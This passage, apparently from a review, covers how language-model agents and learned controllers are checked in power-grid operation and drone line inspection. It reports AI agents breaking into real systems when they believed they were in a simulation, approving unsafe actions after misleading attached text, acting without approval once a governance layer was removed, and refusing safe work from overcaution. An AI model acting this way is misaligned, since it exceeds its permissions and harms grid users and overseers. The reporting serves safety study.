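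Other methods rely on checks alone. *GridSFM* uses the network's answer as a starting point for a conventional solver, so a poor answer should mainly slow the solver down. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) checks a controller's actions with full alternating-current calculations while the controller operates. It uses these checks to calculate an upper limit on the rate at which approved actions break the N-1 criterion. This limit remains valid when conditions change, but an individual approved action can still be unsafe. In the same paper, an approximate score that takes less computation could not replace the full calculations because it became unreliable when the grid was under stress.

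Proofs and checks can both fail if they rely on the same faulty grid records, such as a list that wrongly shows a line as in service.

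## Experiments with language-model agents that propose grid actions

Researchers have measured the effect of faulty grid records most directly in experiments with language-model agents. In most of these systems, the agent interprets a request and proposes an action, conventional solvers do the calculations, and a fixed check tests the action on a digital twin before releasing or refusing it. The check resembles the safety filter described earlier, but it usually passes a refused action to a person instead of choosing a substitute. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested a similar arrangement in simulated process plants, where a safety system takes over if the agents don't find an acceptable plan in time.

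### What agents overlook

In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) describe the Argonne prototype, which has a language-model agent and solvers but no check on the agent's actions. When a user asks a question in plain language, the agent plans the analysis and calls a standard power-flow program. Every number in the answer comes from that program's stored output. All the language models the researchers tried solved the optimal power flow problem on a 118-bus grid.

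The solver keeps the agent from inventing numbers, but the agent still chooses what to calculate and interprets the results. Jin and colleagues asked the six models for the five most critical lines on the same grid. Five models gave the same list and a maximum overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini swapped one line for another and reported 165%. Either the other five models missed a worse outage, or GPT-5 Mini made an error despite using a reliable solver. The researchers had no reference answer to determine which.

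In one example session, the agent reported no violations of voltage or line limits, although the generators produced 373.6 megawatts less than customers were drawing, a gap of almost 9%. It pointed out the gap and suggested explanations, but also called the solution's convergence good. The prototype only analyses grids, so the discrepancy could do no harm, but a control room would need a safeguard to stop any action based on such a result.

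*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents miss. The benchmark hides the correct answers, recalculates each claim and gives credit only for claims backed by a simulation in the agent's log. A conclusion is called "false-safe" when an agent treats a dangerous case as safe without such evidence. In the first test, the agent had to name the 20 worst of 1,035 possible double outages on a 39-bus grid, but could simulate only 80 of them.

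GPT-5.5, the best language model in the test, found 30% of the worst outages on average. A simple program that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%. The agents had a tool that produced the same ranking, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the program by simulating the top 80 in that ranking. Another model, Command-R, found 13% but usually failed to submit a report. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer by changing the generators' output, although they had a tool for that too. Newer models may search better, but these results are a reason to compare even a fluent report with what a simple method finds.

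Agents do better on narrow tasks. Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, gave agents built on three Anthropic models a computer model of a solar plant that failed all eight quality tests because its voltage controls reacted too strongly. The agents had at most five rounds, and the software let them change only four settings, so a poor choice could waste a round but could not alter the plant's protection settings. Two of the agents repaired the plant model in all ten runs, and the one using the smallest Anthropic model did so in nine.

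### Rules for procedure and rules for physics

Fixed software can also enforce procedure. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control layer for an agent working on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The layer restricts the agent to approved tools, limits the number of steps it can take, requires an operator's approval for any action with side effects, and itself inserts every number the operator sees. These four rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models. When the researchers removed the layer, the agent acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it.

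This is strong evidence that such rules belong in software and not in the agent's instructions. But the layer only enforces procedure. If the solver calculated a wrong line flow from a wrong grid model, the layer would still display it. Operator approval has the weaknesses described earlier.

In *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026), five language models restored power to customers after simulated faults on local grids, using reports that were often incomplete or wrong. Over 78,750 runs, a guard that ran a physical check on the agents' actions refused 15,706 of them and let no unsafe action through. Replaying the refused actions showed that 96.4% would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment.

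However, the guard tested each action on the true state of the simulated grid, while the agents received only the reports. No real operator has access to the true state, so the perfect record is a best case. With noisy reports, the best language model fell 8.9% short of the best known restoration plan, on a scale where doing nothing falls 100% short. An idealised version of conventional restoration software fell 5.4% short.

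### The 30% in TwinGridShield

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) examines what happens when the check's model of the grid is wrong. It uses a test grid with 14 buses and 20 lines, and a simplified calculation that ignores voltage. The check blocks any action that would split the grid, overload a line, exceed a generator's limit or cut off too many customers.

In the main experiment, the check released none of the 421 unsafe proposals. This was almost inevitable, because the check used the same model that determined which proposals counted as unsafe. The proposals came from a random generator that Rafy set to choose unsafe actions 84% of the time in the relevant trials, so the experiment does not measure how often a real language model would propose unsafe actions.

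In the second, more informative experiment, Rafy left the check's model unchanged but judged the actions against a grid with different demand or lower line ratings.

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions released, demand wrong | Unsafe actions released, line ratings too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

The 30% is therefore a share of the truly unsafe actions, for the case where the true ratings are 20% below those in the model. If the model gives a line a limit of 100 megawatts and the true limit is 80, the check will release any action that brings the line to between 80 and 100 megawatts, provided it breaks no other rule. Errors in demand affect the check less because they partly cancel out across the grid.

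The exact percentage depends on the grid's spare capacity, and would probably be lower on a grid with more of it. Rafy set each rating at 1.35 times the line's normal flow, with a minimum of 25 megawatts. Cutting 1.35 by 20% leaves 1.08, so many lines had only 8% to spare. Rafy excluded 159 of the 1,000 trials because the grid was already outside its limits before the agent acted. The direction of the error is realistic, since FirstEnergy's ratings in 2003 also assumed more cooling wind than parts of its area had. A stricter threshold of 0.80 would catch every overload in this experiment that came from a 20% rating error, but it would leave a fifth of each line's usable capacity unused when the ratings are right.

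### Why agreement can be worthless

A second opinion is valuable only if it can be right when the first is wrong. The relevant formula is

chance that both miss a danger = chance that the agent misses it × chance that the check then misses it too

If the agent and the check each miss 10% of dangers independently, 1% of dangers get past both. If both read the same wrong record, the check misses nearly everything the agent misses, so close to 10% get past both. This is called common-cause failure, and it also disabled FirstEnergy's standby server when that server took over the stalled alarm program.

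One defence is to check whether the system's components contradict each other. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a chain of three AI components, one to forecast demand and renewable output, one to estimate voltages and one to control batteries and solar output. In the worst case, a unit or scaling error in the last component's message pushed the voltage to 1.067 per unit, above the limit of 1.05, although every measurement was correct and no component reported a fault. A verifier that compared the components' outputs with measurements and a simple physical model kept the voltage at that step to 1.043.

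The verifier missed most messages that were out of date but internally consistent, because hour-old grid data can still be consistent with every physical law. A wrong entry in the grid's records is even harder to detect with a physical model, because the model may contain the same error.

### Solar units on the wrong phase

Xia (2026) tested this problem in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* by simulating a 123-bus feeder (a local network that carries power from a substation to customers) with 26 solar systems. One simulation represents the true grid, which neither the agent nor the check can see. A second represents the grid as the operator's records describe it. Each request is to raise the output of a group of solar systems that the operator has restricted, and the check has to decide whether the voltage would stay at or below 1.05 per unit. Xia generated 1,654 requests, all of which would take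 the true voltage close to the limit or slightly over it.

The most troublesome record errors concerned phases. A feeder normally has three conductors, called phases, whose voltage cycles are staggered, and a small solar installation connects to only one of them. If the records name the wrong phase, the model adds the extra power to the wrong conductor. The model may then show acceptable voltages even though the real power could push the voltage on another conductor above its limit.

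The ordinary check in the study simulates the request on the operator's model and looks for measurements that contradict each other. Xia added two sources of independent evidence. The first is four voltage readings from customers' meters near the solar systems. The second is a trial step, in which the solar systems carry out a quarter or half of the requested increase while the meters record the response.

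| Check | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase in records | Unsafe requests approved, wrong line data | Safe requests refused, records correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 24% | 3% |
| Ordinary with a 0.5% safety margin | 13% | 0% | 51% |
| Ordinary with a 1% safety margin | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary plus meter readings | 28% | 12% | 21% |
| Ordinary plus trial step | 21% | 23% | 3% |
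| Ordinary plus both | 12% | 10% | 22% |

Independent evidence cut approvals of unsafe requests from 42% to 12% when a solar system was on the wrong phase. A margin of 0.5% did about as well against this error, and better against wrong line data, but it refused more than twice as many safe requests. The trial step alone halved unsafe approvals and, when the records were correct, did not increase refusals. Almost all of the combined check's added refusals therefore come from the meter readings.

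The phase figures are based on only 98 unsafe requests. Sampling error alone allows for true rates of roughly 33 to 52% for the ordinary check and 7 to 20% for the combined one, so the combined check is clearly better, but by an uncertain amount. Some larger errors were easier to catch. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, the measurements were so plainly inconsistent with the model that the ordinary check approved no unsafe requests. However, it also refused every safe request, and would have continued to do so until somebody corrected the records.

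If someone deliberately falsifies the shared data, the ordinary check can approve nearly all unsafe requests. Independent readings help even more in that case than they do with accidental errors.

### The meter check, worked through

Suppose the operator's software estimates the voltage at a solar system as 1.041 and predicts that the request will raise it by 0.006. The ordinary check calculates

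1.041 + 0.006 = 1.047

and approves, because the limit is 1.05. A meter at the same place reads 1.046. The second check uses the same predicted rise but starts from the reading:

1.046 + 0.006 = 1.052

It refuses. The meter reading has to be able to override the estimate, and averaging the two would prevent that here, since 1.0435 + 0.006 = 1.0495, which passes.

This check still uses the model's predicted rise, and a wrong phase makes that prediction wrong too. Suppose the meter reads 1.041 and the model again predicts a rise of 0.006, but the true rise will be 0.012. The meter check calculates 1.047 and approves the action, but the voltage ends at 1.053. A half-size trial should expose the mistake, because the voltage would rise by 0.006 instead of the predicted 0.003.

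Whether the check can detect the discrepancy depends on the noise in the readings. Each reading in the simulation has a random error of about 0.001, so the difference between two readings has an error of √2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0014. The discrepancy of 0.003 after a half-size trial is about twice that. After a quarter-size trial it is only 0.0015, which is hard to distinguish from noise with one meter but easier with several.

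Xia's check uses the quarter-size trial when a larger one might break the limit, so the trial is least informative where the voltage is already high. In a later experiment, 44 of 135 releases that passed after a quarter-size trial were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size trial. Trial size does not explain the whole difference, because the check uses the smaller trial in the more dangerous cases.

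The meters are not fully independent either. A utility's records also list which phase each meter is on, and in the study these labels contain the same errors as the model's, so the check can use an accurate voltage reading from the wrong conductor. A utility could reduce this dependence by sending a technician to confirm the phase or by inferring it from patterns in the meters' voltage data. Xia describes the second method as an active field of research.

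### How high the price would be in practice

The 22% refusal rate would be much lower in ordinary operation, because Xia chose difficult requests. Every safe request brought the voltage to between 1.040 and 1.0495. The meter readings led to the refusal of 56% of safe requests that brought the voltage within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that left it between 0.75% and 1% away.

Suppose a utility receives 1,000 requests a year, and 950 of them are safe by a wide margin. The other 50 resemble those in the study, half safe and half unsafe. If the check approves all 950 and wrongly refuses 22% of the 25 safe requests in the second group, it refuses about 6 of 975 safe requests, or 0.6%. The benefit would shrink in the same way, since the extra evidence matters only for requests near the limit. A refused request goes to an operator along with the test it failed, so the refusal need not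 be final.

Adding meters does not always improve the check. The combined check refused 11% of safe requests with one meter and 37% with sixteen, because each additional reading is another chance for a meter error to push a result past the limit. Making the meters more accurate helps more than adding them. When the fixed error of each meter fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, the share of safe requests that failed the meter check fell from 36% to 9%.

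The experiment was simulated on one feeder, using snapshots in which demand and sunshine did not change. On a real feeder, reading meters on demand takes minutes, and a passing cloud can change solar output in that time. Xia, the study's only author, built the feeder model, the errors, the checks and the scoring. The study guards against some obvious biases, for example by giving every check the same meter readings and by testing some settings on cases that were not used to choose them. Still, another team should repeat the experiment on a different feeder, preferably with errors found in a real utility's records.

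### What the agents did with the meters

Xia then put three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in charge of the decisions. The models could consult the operator's estimate, simulate the request, read the meters and run a trial step. They did not have to check anything, but they read the meters in 89 to 100% of runs.

This caution reduced voltage violations. When the records had a wrong phase, a simple program that trusted the estimate broke the voltage limit on 13 of 23 unsafe requests, compared with four for Haiku, one for Sonnet and none for Opus. With the checking rules written into their instructions, the agents broke the limit on one, four and two requests respectively, which is no clear improvement. A program that followed the same written rules exactly broke it on six, because rules short enough for a prompt are cruder than the statistical tests in the full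 check.

The agents were also too cautious. On requests that were safe in full and came with correct data, they released only 68 to 76% of the power that the solar systems had asked to produce, mostly because they approved only part of a request. The simple program released 96% when the full check supervised it. There were only 23 such requests, and they may have been easier than average, since the same check refused 22% of safe requests in the main experiment.

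The models tended to check releases, but nothing guaranteed that they would. In three runs, misleading text attached to a request led Haiku or Sonnet to approve an unsafe release in full. To test a compulsory check, Xia gave both models the full check as a tool. In one version they could ignore it, and in the other the grid carried out only releases that the tool had approved.

| Who decides | Limit broken, tool optional | Limit broken, tool compulsory |
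|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| A program that releases only what the tool has approved | 11 of 164 | 11 of 164 |
| A program that never uses the tool | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Requiring the agents to get the tool's approval did not reduce violations, and the small increases are within the range of chance. When the tool was optional, Haiku already used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet used it in all of them. Nearly all the remaining violations came from releases that the tool had wrongly approved, so requiring its approval could not prevent them. They could be prevented only by giving the tool better evidence.

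The last row of the table is still a good reason to make the check compulsory. The program that never used the tool broke the limit 72 times when it could act without approval. When it needed approval, it never broke the limit, but it also released no power. An operator cannot know in advance whether the next version of an agent will check as carefully as this one. The requirement reduced the safe power released by 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet, though these differences may be due to chance.

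### Keeping the twin apart from the grid

All these designs assume that a command sent to the digital twin stays there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. An agent that believes it is practising may try actions it would avoid on live equipment, and calling the environment a simulation does not stop its commands from reaching that equipment.

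It is safer to give the twin no network route to the equipment and the agent no credentials for it. In TwinGridShield's design, only the component that releases approved actions can pass commands to the control system. Before connecting an agent, a utility can test that separation by sending a harmless command from the twin's side and confirming that nothing in the substation receives it.

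## Trials of inspection drones and tests of their defect detection

Evidence about learned grid control comes mostly from simulations, but inspection drones already fly beside real power lines and sometimes hit them. A drone can also fly safely but miss a defect that causes an outage or a fire months later. Missed defects are much harder to study than crashes, because crashes lead to accident reports while a cracked insulator that passes inspection goes unreported.

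### Why drones hit wires

Many drones sense obstacles with cameras or with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Wires are difficult for both because they are thin and have few visible features. Girard, Parkison and Hamelin (2025), in *Model-Based Real-Time Pose and Sag Estimation of Overhead Power Lines Using LiDAR*, used scans from a drone flight at an energised 315-kilovolt line. Conductors reflect only a few laser points each, and some reflect none. Software can also confuse these points with those from trees or pylons.

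Their solution is to look for the whole set of conductors at once. A hanging wire follows a known curve:

height = a × [cosh(x ÷ a) − 1]

where x is the horizontal distance from the lowest point and a sets the sag. Because the conductors on a line have nearly the same shape and a known spacing, the program can work out the position of one that the scanner missed. In simulations, each scan contained about 30 points from conductors. With 50 false points added, the fitted curves accounted for 98% as many points as the true curves did. With 200 false points, this fell to 54%.

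In the test on the real line, the model included the six conductors but not the two ground wires, so the program treated reflections from the ground wires as noise. This is acceptable for locating a particular conductor, but a collision-avoidance system must not ignore real wires that are missing from its model.

Radar can detect wires more reliably. In *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance*, Malleo and Ebeido (2026) fitted six small radars to a drone so that it could sense in every direction. The long-range front radar typically detected power lines from more than 10 metres away, and the others from about 7 metres. The drone even avoided a steel wire 1.2 millimetres thick. Malleo and Ebeido demonstrated individual manoeuvres but gave no failure rate. They also flew the drone at a decommissioned line, where no current could disturb its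 instruments.

Ordinary drones often lack such sensors. In May 2026, a small drone surveying high-voltage lines in Sutton, south London, struck one of them. According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026), the pilot was flying by onboard video and relying on automatic obstacle avoidance, which the manufacturer had not designed to detect power lines. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 299622* records that a drone inspecting power lines in Queensland in 2017 touched one and crashed. The network also reports that a drone doing close inspection work in Wales in 2022 clipped a dangling wire. A map of the site would probably not have shown that wire.

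Accidents with drones used for other work give an idea of the harm an inspection drone could cause by hitting a line. A crop-spraying drone in South Australia brought down a high-voltage line and cut power to 58 customers for more than three and a half hours, according to SA Power Networks' *Urgent warning about agricultural drones and powerlines*. In August 2025, a drone taking off in Kent to help with an emergency hit a telegraph cable and then a bystander, whose injured hand needed hospital treatment (AAIB (2026)).

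### Stopping in time

To stop before it reaches a wire, a drone needs a distance of

v × t + v² ÷ (2a) + margin

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it starts to brake and a is its deceleration. Malleo and Ebeido use the last two terms to decide when to brake. The delay also matters, because their radars report ten times a second and a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers a metre between reports.

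Suppose the delay before braking is 0.2 seconds, the drone can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and its operator wants a margin of 1 metre. At 10 metres per second, the drone needs 11.3 metres: 2 for the delay, 8.3 to brake and 1 for the margin. If it detects the wire from 10 metres away, it will hit the wire. At 9 metres per second, it needs about 9.6 metres and stops in time. If poor visibility cuts the detection range to 5 metres, the highest safe speed falls to 5.8 metres per second. A tailwind that reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared raises the distance needed at 9 metres per second to 12.9 metres.

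The Danish drone brakes to a moderate speed and then steers around the wire without having to stop. This helps explain how it could avoid lines while flying at 10 metres per second or more. However, the paper gives two approach speeds for the same demonstration, 5 metres per second in the text and more than 10 in the caption, so the drone's safety margin at high speed is uncertain.

### Compass errors, wind, lost links and low batteries

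A drone with a wrong compass heading can make its own position errors worse. Suppose wind pushes a drone off its position while its compass is wrong by 140 degrees. The component of the autopilot's corrective thrust in the intended direction is cos 140° = −0.77, so about three-quarters of the thrust moves the drone further away. The autopilot responds to the growing error by increasing the thrust.

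In Gloucestershire in 2019, a drone drifted, accelerated and crashed shortly after taking off from a bridge above a railway. The operator later measured compass errors of up to 140 degrees near the high-voltage cables below the bridge (AAIB). In Sydney in 2021, a drone accelerated to full speed and shattered a hotel window, and the flying glass caused minor injuries, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). Electromagnetic interference had caused its compass to fail, Australian Aviation reports. Inspection drones have to fly close to similar sources of interference, although neither of these drones was inspecting a power line.

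Wind and outdated plans have also caused collisions. At Hinkley Point in 2017, a change in the wind made a survey drone turn more widely than usual. It overshot its waypoints, flew over a construction site, descended as programmed and hit a crane (AAIB). Another drone hit a crane in Kent that year while its autopilot was correctly repeating a pre-programmed survey. The crane had arrived since the previous flight, and the pilot had not allowed for it (AAIB (2018)).

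Drones can also lose their radio links. In September 2023 in West Lothian, an energy company's drone lost contact with its controller during a power line inspection, struck the structure supporting the conductors and fell (AAIB (2024)). Australian investigators received 94 reports of partly or completely lost data links between 2017 and 2020. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues (2025)) reviews 458 papers, in which network disconnection is the most frequently discussed specific threat, though this measures researchers' interest and not the frequency of accidents.

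A low battery leaves a drone pilot little time to correct other mistakes. In Derby in January 2024, a pilot on an urgent search cancelled his drone's automatic return because he thought he could finish. The drone then began to land by itself and hit trees when he tried to steer it clear of other obstacles (AAIB).

Like the battery records, these reports can't be used to calculate an accident rate or to distinguish learned components from conventional ones. Many are also based on the pilot's own account.

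### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a complex controller without trusting it completely. It pairs the complex controller, which performs well but has no safety guarantee, with a simple, safe one, and a monitor switches between them. Engineers originally developed Simplex to test new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not complete the mission, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. Like a safety filter for grid actions, Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, but it transfers control altogether instead of replacing individual commands.

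For a drone, the safe controller could brake and hover, and the monitor could use the stopping-distance formula to decide when to switch to it. Suppose a learned controller is flying the drone towards a wire at 9 metres per second, so the drone needs 9.6 metres to stop, including a 1-metre margin. The radar measures 10 metres, so the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. At the next reading, a tenth of a second later, the wire is 9.1 metres away and the monitor switches to the safe controller. The drone travels 1.8 metres before the brakes take effect and 6.75 metres while braking, so it stops about half a metre from the wire. It uses up part of the margin because the monitor can react only when a new reading arrives. If the monitor had waited until the drone was 5 metres away, the safe controller could not have prevented a collision.

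The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable. The drone should also have some extra distance from the wire first, or control could switch back and forth several times a second.

Simplex fails if the same fault affects both controllers or prevents the monitor from detecting danger. For example, a monitor that uses the same camera as the learned controller can miss the same wire. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating learned components gives limited protection because the copies tend to share faults, and it favours different algorithms or sensors. In Rugby in 2021, magnetic interference caused a drone to lose its heading reference, which also stopped it from responding to the return-home command (AAIB).

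A drone's fallback can work as designed and still be wrong for the site. In January 2022, a surveillance drone lost its link near Hendrina power station in South Africa and took the most direct route back to its launch point, as programmed. It was flying at about 400 feet, and a cooling tower roughly 460 feet high stood in the way. According to the operator's reconstruction in the Accident and Incident Investigations Division's *Limited Accident Investigation Report* (2022), the drone's vision sensors stopped it in front of the tower. It probably hovered there until its battery ran out, then fell into the reservoir at the base. Climbing above the tallest structure before returning would have avoided this.

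Landing a drone can do more harm than continuing its flight. In Queensland, a Wing delivery drone landed on an 11,000-volt power line in what the company called a precautionary controlled landing. About 2,000 homes lost power for 45 minutes and 300 for three hours, according to The Robot Report. In Lancashire in 2022, a drone that was losing battery power began an automatic landing, became erratic and struck a person who was not involved in the flight (AAIB).

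Cutting the motors is the simplest fallback, but its safety also depends on the surroundings. In Durham in March 2025, one of 540 drones in a swarm left its permitted area because its satellite positioning was unreliable. Its motors cut out automatically at a height of 196 metres, and it landed 50 metres outside the zone the organisers had kept clear (AAIB). Operators therefore need to choose a fallback for each site and test it there, including with the link or compass switched off.

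### Autonomous inspection of an unmapped tower

*Autonomous Inspection of Power Line Insulators with UAV* (2026), by Riss, Krátký and colleagues, describes a drone that finds and photographs insulators without knowing how many a tower has or where they are. The drone does need the tower's maximum height and width, its approximate coordinates and those of the neighbouring towers. It uses these to plan a path around both sides of the tower and to stay out of the spaces between towers, where the lines hang. The method also assumes that no trees or other structures stand close by.

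As the drone follows this path, a neural network draws a box around each insulator in the camera image. The software keeps the lidar points that fall inside the box, combines three successive detections and groups the points into clusters. It then fits a line through the nearest cluster and uses the points close to that line to locate the insulator. The drone flies to suitable viewpoints, photographs the insulator and returns to the path.

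Riss and colleagues tested the system on one high-voltage tower, with a speed limit of 1 metre per second. The position error averaged 0.16 metres both horizontally and vertically, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.11 metres respectively, which is accurate enough to aim a camera. The low speed also provides a large safety margin, since a drone that brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds needs only about 0.4 metres to stop. But Riss and colleagues do not name the site, give the number of flights or report whether a safety pilot had to intervene, so we can't tell from their paper how often the system would fail on a hundred towers.

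The detector did much worse in the field than would be expected from the position errors. It scored 0.81 in simulation and 0.17 on real images from a day not in the training data. Riss and colleagues blame fogged lenses and poor light, which were underrepresented in the training images. They trained separate networks for the simulator and the real world, so the drop is not simply a failure to transfer from one to the other.

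The score of 0.17 is an average of the network's precision at several levels of strictness, from accepting boxes that overlap the true position by at least 50% to accepting only those that overlap it by at least 95%. Loose boxes therefore lower the score sharply, and it should not be read as the share of insulators found. A drone also sees each insulator in many frames and needs only a few good detections to locate it. However, the average position error covers only the insulators that the drone located, so any that it missed do not affect the figure.

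### Checking missions that AI writes

A drone can also crash because its mission program is wrong. Language models can write these programs from plain-language requests. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) presents a system that checks the programs in stages before a drone flies. The system first checks that the code is valid, uses only functions the drone has, and includes everything the user asked for. It then runs the program in a simulator and checks the flight path for collisions, wrong altitudes and gaps in coverage. If a check fails, the system sends a description of the problem to the language model, which tries again.

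With OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, as both writer and checker, the number of successful runs out of ten was:

| Mission | One attempt, no AeroEval | With AeroEval, up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 | 10 |
| Farm survey | 1 | 8 |
| Cable inspection | 9 | 10 |
| Radio tower inspection | 0 | 6 |
| Search and track | 5 | 10 |
| Total out of 50 | 17 | 44 |

Part of this gain comes from the extra attempts. The comparison is fairer on 20 simple navigation tasks, where the rival system could also revise its programs after a simulation. The rival system completed 11 of these tasks, and 19 with AeroEval.

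Both kinds of check were necessary. When each version could revise a program at most three times, the success rate was 44% with only the code check, 56% with only the path check and 88% with both. Without the path check, eight of ten delivery programs flew the drone straight into a building. Tower inspection was the hardest task, taking 12.8 attempts on average, because the drone had to search an area at the right height and spacing, find the tower, inspect it and then resume the search.

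These success rates are less reliable than they look because a run counts as successful when AeroEval's own checks accept the program. Experts labelled 15 simulated flights, 12 of them as failures, and the path checker wrongly accepted three of the 12. With so few cases, the true share of failures it accepts could be anywhere between about 5% and 57%. In the main test, 103 of the 293 programs passed the code checks but failed later. If the path checker missed a quarter of the bad programs that remained after the code checks, about 34 of the fewer than 50 programs it accepted would have been bad. If it missed 5%, only about five would have been.

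The path checker is a language model that reads the drone's coordinates and a written description of the obstacles. An ordinary geometry program could determine whether a path crosses a building and would give the same answer every time. The language model is more useful for requirements that are hard to write as a formula.

Three of AeroEval's accepted programs also flew successfully on a small drone in an open field after an expert had reviewed them, but none was an inspection mission. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, recommend moving from pure simulation to simulation with the real flight computer, then to controlled flights (inside safety nets, for example) and finally to the field. They say many commercial developers skip the early stages and rely heavily on real flights. AeroEval, by contrast, tested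 hundreds of programs in simulation but only three in real flights.

### When image recognition gets worse without an alarm

After a flight, the safety of the line depends on whether the photographs show any defects and whether anyone notices them. The detector in the tower trial only had to find insulators, which is easier than finding a crack in one. It scored poorly on a new day, and defect detectors may also do so because they look for smaller features. If developers divide images from the same flights at random between training and testing, the two sets share the same towers, light and lens. A utility should instead test a detector on lines, seasons and cameras that it has never seen.

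During normal operation, there are no correct answers to compare a drone's detections with, so its performance can fall without anyone noticing. Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection*, tested whether a language model could monitor that performance. A small neural network marked the power lines in aerial photographs. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then rated each marked image from 1 to 5 and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers added artificial fog, rain, snow, shadow and sun flare to the photographs, and repeated every rating five times.

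Fog lowered the average rating by about 3.1 points and the confidence by about 0.74. Ratings fell more in heavier rain and snow, but even in the heaviest snow they fell by less than one point. Deeper shadow had slightly less effect than light shadow. All five ratings agreed for 78 to 91% of images, depending on the conditions. The confidence values were identical for 70% of clear images but only 33% of foggy ones.

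Agreement on ratings was highest in fog, at 91%. Hossain and colleagues explain that the small network often found few or no lines there, which made the images easy to rate as bad. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. It also doesn't prove accuracy, since a judge can repeat the same mistake five times. The study tested only whether the ratings were repeatable and whether they fell when the images got worse. Researchers could also check how closely the ratings follow the network's errors, because the dataset contains hand-drawn outlines of the real power lines.

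If fog completely hides a line, a language model checking the small network's work from the same photograph can't tell whether the network missed the line or there was nothing to mark. It can still recognise that the image is too poor to use, which is reason enough to order another flight. Utilities can also run a cheaper check by comparing the software's count with their records, which don't depend on the image. If the records list twelve insulators on a tower and the software found nine, three still need inspecting.

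### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a utility photographs 10,000 insulators, of which 100 are defective. A detector finds 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 5% of the sound insulators. It produces 90 true alarms and 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false ones, and it misses 10 defects. The share of alarms that are real is

90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Most alarms are false because only 1% of the insulators are defective. On a polluted stretch of coast where 5% were defective, about half of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

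In a second hypothetical case, a fogged lens makes the detector less sensitive to everything, so it finds only 60% of the defects but also wrongly flags only 2% of the sound insulators. The table compares the two cases with an imaginary human inspector, and all the rates are invented.

| Inspection of 10,000 insulators | Defects found | Defects missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
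|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, clear images | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Detector, fogged lens | 60 | 40 | 198 | 23% |
| Human inspector who finds 80% and wrongly flags 1% | 80 | 20 | 99 | 45% |

With the fogged lens, the detector misses four times as many defects, but a larger share of its alarms are correct, so engineers who see only the alarms would think it had improved.

Random checks are a slow way to find defects that the detector missed. With clear images, the detector leaves 9,415 insulators unflagged, and 10 of them are defective. An engineer who examined 300 of the unflagged insulators at random would have only about a 28% chance of finding at least one defect. The random checks suggested earlier for ranked maintenance lists therefore need large samples. Planting known defects, as suggested for outage requests, measures the detection rate much faster, provided they resemble the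 defects on the utility's own lines.

### Comparison with human inspectors

According to EPRI's *Automated Visual Line Inspections*, utilities usually combine ground patrols with flights in crewed aircraft, which is costly and slow. Drones can cover some ground faster than people on foot, and they can photograph equipment from above, which gives a better view than an inspector has with binoculars. The photographs help only if a person or software recognises the defects in them.

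The tower trial did not compare the drone with human inspectors. A fair comparison would have both examine the same insulators and then send a crew to check them up close, including a sample neither had flagged. Without that sample, a defect both missed would count as a correct result for both. The crew would also need to record how severe each defect is, because missing ten chipped insulators may matter less than missing one that is about to drop a live conductor.

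Utilities often choose between having a person look at every photograph and having one look only at those the software flagged. At one minute each, 10,000 photographs take 167 hours and 585 alarms take fewer than 10. But people who review only the alarms never see the 10 defects the software missed, and they may dismiss some true alarms because most alarms are false. If they dismiss one true alarm in ten, the utility finds 81 of the 100 defects, about as many as the imaginary inspector in the table.

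### From a missed defect to a failure

A missed defect can affect decisions long after the flight. If the software misses a defective insulator, the maintenance system records that the insulator passed inspection, and the next inspection may be years away. Software that ranks equipment by risk uses that record to move the insulator down its list, so crews visit other places first. If developers later train a new detector on the utility's records, the training data will label the defective insulator as sound.

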